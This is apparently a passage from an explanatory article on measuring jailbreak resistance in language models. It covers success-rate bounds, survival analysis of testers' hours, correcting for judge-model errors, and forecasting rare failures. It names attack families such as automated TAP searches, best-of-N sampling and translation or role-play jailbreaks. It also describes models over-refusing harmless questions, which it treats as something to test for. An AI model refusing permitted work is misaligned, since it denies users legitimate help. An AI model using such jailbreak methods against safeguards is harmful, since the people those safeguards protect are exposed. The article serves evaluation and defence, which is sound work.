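For larger samples the bound is close to 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

The bound is weaker when attempts are clustered by tester. If 50 testers made six attempts each and the correlation is again 0.1, the 300 attempts are equivalent to 200 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1.5%. The correlation has to be estimated from other attacks, because differences between testers can't be measured when no attempt succeeds.

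The bound also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. Three hundred failed role-play attempts set no upper limit on the success rate of a new family of attacks.

### When some testers never succeed

When an attacker is determined, the time until the first success can matter more than the average success rate, and expert hours have become a common measure of that time. Some testers will run out of time before they succeed, and leaving them out of the analysis makes a model look weaker than it is.

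Suppose five experts each have up to ten hours to break the large model. One succeeds after two hours, one after four and one after eight. The fourth leaves after five hours without success, and the fifth works all ten hours and fails. The three successes took 4.7 hours on average, but that average excludes the two experts who did not succeed.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, keeps them in. At each success, it multiplies the share still unsuccessful by the proportion of remaining testers who didn't succeed at that moment:

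| Hours | Testers still working | What happens | Estimated share still unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | One succeeds | 4/5 = 80% |
| 4 | 4 | One succeeds | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 5 | 3 | One leaves | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | One succeeds | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 10 | 1 | Time runs out | 30% |

The estimated chance of a break within ten hours is 70%. The area under this curve gives an average of 6.6 hours before success or the time limit. The method assumes that the person who left was as likely to succeed as those who stayed. That assumption fails if someone leaves because nothing is working, so organisers should record why people stop. Five testers are also far too few for a precise estimate.

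*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to automated attacks, counting strategies tried instead of hours spent. It adds up the cumulative share of requests broken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to the limit. If 60% of requests to one model break on the first of ten strategies and no more break later, the total is 6.0. If the same 60% break on a second model only at the tenth strategy, the total is 0.6. The final success rate is 60% for both, but the second model is much harder to break.

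They also use a Cox model, which estimates how a factor changes the chance of success at each step for attackers who haven't yet succeeded. They compare languages with it, and it would work equally well for model sizes. It assumes the factor has the same proportional effect throughout. That assumption would fail if a large model stopped easy attacks at the start but did no better than a small one against an expert in the eighth hour, so organisers should plot the curves before relying on a single ratio.

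In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), TAP, an automated attack, succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5, and 247 of those successes came at the first step. A short test will therefore find most of what such a program can. This is weak evidence about people inventing new attacks, who may need hours before anything works.

Organisers should log working time from the start, because it is hard to reconstruct later. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on its filters, estimated red teamers' hours by counting blocks of time in which they sent queries, and set the block length to match the hours participants reported in a survey. The paper acknowledges that people may overstate their hours and that heavy traffic may come from a script.

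### Decide who judges, and check the judge

Many early studies counted any answer without a refusal as a successful attack, which can be misleading. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that GPT-4's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden requests in six categories and a judge model that scores each answer:

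$$\mathrm{score} = (1-\mathrm{refused})\times\frac{\mathrm{specific}+\mathrm{convincing}}{2}$$

The judge marks "refused" as 0 or 1 and rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0 however well written it is. For other answers, the scorer converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. An answer about forged tickets that is fairly convincing (4) but vague (2) gets 0.75 and 0.25, for a score of 0.5.

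On 1,361 answers that five people had also rated, StrongREJECT's scores differed from the human ones by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.58 for a simple search for refusal phrases. But a convincing answer can still be wrong, and Souly and colleagues chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer within an hour. For expert subjects such as biology, a campaign needs experts to check whether the instructions would work.

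Two studies disagree sharply about how far such judges can be trusted. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other, second only to JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that judges do little better than chance on the output of attacks. Of the 6,642 answers that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other judges were then right only slightly more than half the time on a balanced selection.

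The selection of answers probably explains much of the disagreement. Every answer in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had already been flagged by one judge, so the sample contains many cases that fool judges. Many came from best-of-N sampling, in which false alarms accumulate. The definition of harm can't easily explain the disagreement, because the paper's labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. That should have produced more harmful labels. A judge can therefore be accurate on typical answers and still be wrong about most of the successes in a long automated attack.

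Judge errors can also reverse a ranking. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N sampling looked like the strongest attack in one comparison, but it became the weakest once the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms. In Niloy and Rahaman's study, a judge that searched for refusal phrases gave attack success rates of 16.8% on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. A language model judging the same answers gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so the first judge missed refusals with curly ones, which made up at least 49 of the 102 apparent successes against Llama-3.1-8B.

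Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge detects and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected result is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose the ticket company's judge detects 90% of real successes on both models. It wrongly flags 5% of the small model's failures but 20% of the large model's, because the large model writes long, friendly refusals. On novel attacks, the true rates of 60% and 55% would come out as 56% and 58.5%, and the large model would look worse. Knowing the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this. The company needs error rates for each model and each type of attack, and can then work backwards:

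$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

To estimate those error rates, people should label every answer the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. The labelers should see the original request and the answer, but not the model's name or the attack. At least two people should label each answer, since even the reviewers in the 2022 study agreed only moderately. A panel of automatic judges is a poor substitute, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

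### Measure refusals and usefulness too

The large model might resist known attacks because it tends to refuse anything about tickets. The company should therefore ask both models harmless questions, such as how to spot a forged ticket or replace a lost one, and put some of them in the same wrappers as the attacks. If the large model refuses a harmless question whenever it comes in a role-play, it has learned to avoid role-play rather than to recognise forgery.

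Tests on harmless prompts need as much care as the attacks. Niloy and Rahaman tested three filters on only ten harmless prompts. Even if a filter blocked none of the ten, its true rate of blocking harmless prompts could be as high as 26%. They didn't test whether their most effective defence, a reminder to the model to refuse harmful requests, also made it refuse harmless ones.

The usefulness of answers matters because attacks that overcome refusals often make the answers worse. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that any drop in score had to come from worse answers. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. GPT-4o also tended to do worse on ordinary exam questions when they were wrapped in those jailbreaks.

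This may affect a larger model less. Suppose successful novel attacks get answers with an average usefulness of 0.2 from the small model and 0.7 from the large one. Multiplying by the success rates gives an average usefulness per attempt of 0.12 and 0.39. The attacker gets about three times as much from the large model, even though its ASR is five points lower. Campaigns that compare models of different sizes should report this product beside the success rate.

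### Forecast failures too rare to see

A test with a few thousand prompts can miss behaviour that appears once in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that didn't produce the behaviour in testing may still have a probability of 0.1%. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts rises.

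Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. The method transforms it to

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln Q(n))$$

and assumes that, for large *n*, ψ rises in a straight line with ln *n*. It fits the line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and extends it. As an invented example, suppose the one-in-100 prompt has a probability of 0.01% and the one-in-1,000 prompt 0.1%. Then −ln *Q* has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a quarter less, and it keeps falling by a quarter with every tenfold increase:

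| Number of prompts | Forecast probability for the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The team tested the method on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. The forecasts were much closer in a smaller test that sampled complete answers.

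The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. The ticket company can use it to estimate how often a known family of attacks will succeed among a million customers. It can't forecast a family nobody has tried, because those attacks come from a different source.

Estimating very small probabilities takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by steering a copy of the model towards the harmful behaviour, sampling from that copy, and correcting for how much more likely the steering made each answer.

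### Retest after every patch

When the company trains against a novel attack, the next campaign should move that attack to the frozen list and add an unfamiliar one to the novel set. Otherwise the "novel" success rate will fall with every release, even if the model never learns to resist attacks it hasn't seen.

After a patch, the company should rerun the attack that prompted it, variants of that attack, the rest of the frozen list and the harmless questions. If only the original attack fails, the patch is narrow. The only direct test of whether the patch helps against other attack families is a new search for attacks by people who haven't seen it. Some held-out families should stay secret for later rounds, and each can be used only until the developers learn what it is.

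How fast a company patches also affects the risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates what happens if someone publishes a universal jailbreak after release. Each simulated attacker starts at a random time and progresses slowly while the safeguards work. When the jailbreak appears, an attacker who had reached, say, a 10% chance of success moves to the point where an attacker facing no safeguards would have had that chance, and continues at the faster rate. Developers can run the simulation many times to estimate how much risk a jailbreak adds, and use the result to decide how quickly they must respond. The result depends on guesses about the number of attackers and the damage each could do.

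### What to publish, and how to look after testers

A useful report gives the number of successes and attempts for every model and attack family, the number of testers, the budget, and the dates on which the model and its filters last changed. It should also give the judge's error rates and how often the model refuses harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Readers usually can't correct for a different budget or judge unless the researchers kept a detailed log of every attempt.

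Organisers should send working prompts and dangerous answers to the developer first, and keep many of them private. The report can still describe the attack family and its success rate. Organisers can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the frozen list, which reveals nothing about its contents but lets them prove later that they didn't change it.

Red teaming and labelling the answers both expose people to unpleasant material. Testers and labellers should know the subjects in advance, be able to refuse any of them and stop without losing pay, and have someone to talk to afterwards. Paying by the hour is fairer than paying per attack and removes the incentive to send the same quick template repeatedly, as some of the 2022 crowdworkers did. Testers also need written permission from the model's provider. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided commercial models partly because sending them harmful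 requests often led to suspended accounts.

### Official guidance and open disagreements

Official statistical guidance is recent and deals mostly with fixed benchmarks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to statistical models for evaluation, AI 800-3, in February 2026. According to NIST's *New Report*, the guide separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. In red teaming, the frozen list of attacks is like the benchmark and other attacks from the same families are like the wider population, while attacks from a new family fall outside both.

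A companion draft, AI 800-2, sets out preliminary practices for automated benchmark tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and described adoption as voluntary. The draft does not cover human testers who invent attacks.

Institutions that run red-teaming campaigns measure resistance differently. The UK AI Security Institute times its experts' search for a universal jailbreak, OpenAI's adaptive tests require a model to withstand every one of several attempts, and Gray Swan's contests report average attack success. These measures can rank the same models differently, and the right one depends on the threat. Average attack success helps assess the risk from many casual users, but the time experts need is more informative about the risk from a patient specialist.

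Practitioners also disagree about how to estimate uncertainty. Miller considers ordinary standard errors sufficient for most evaluations and sees no need for bootstrapping, which resamples the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions along with their paraphrases. NIST favours models like the equation with β<sub>3</sub> above, which can be more precise but rest on more assumptions. The three approaches should give similar answers when there are many testers and moderate success rates, but they may differ when there are eight attack families and hardly any successes. In that case, it is safer to report the raw counts.

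Researchers also disagree about whether red teaming should produce success rates at all. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many exercises aim only to discover what can go wrong, which takes only one working example. Testers who aim for a high success rate may keep using an attack that works and stop exploring. A campaign could reserve part of its time for exploration that doesn't count towards any rate, then group the attacks it finds into families for the next measured round.
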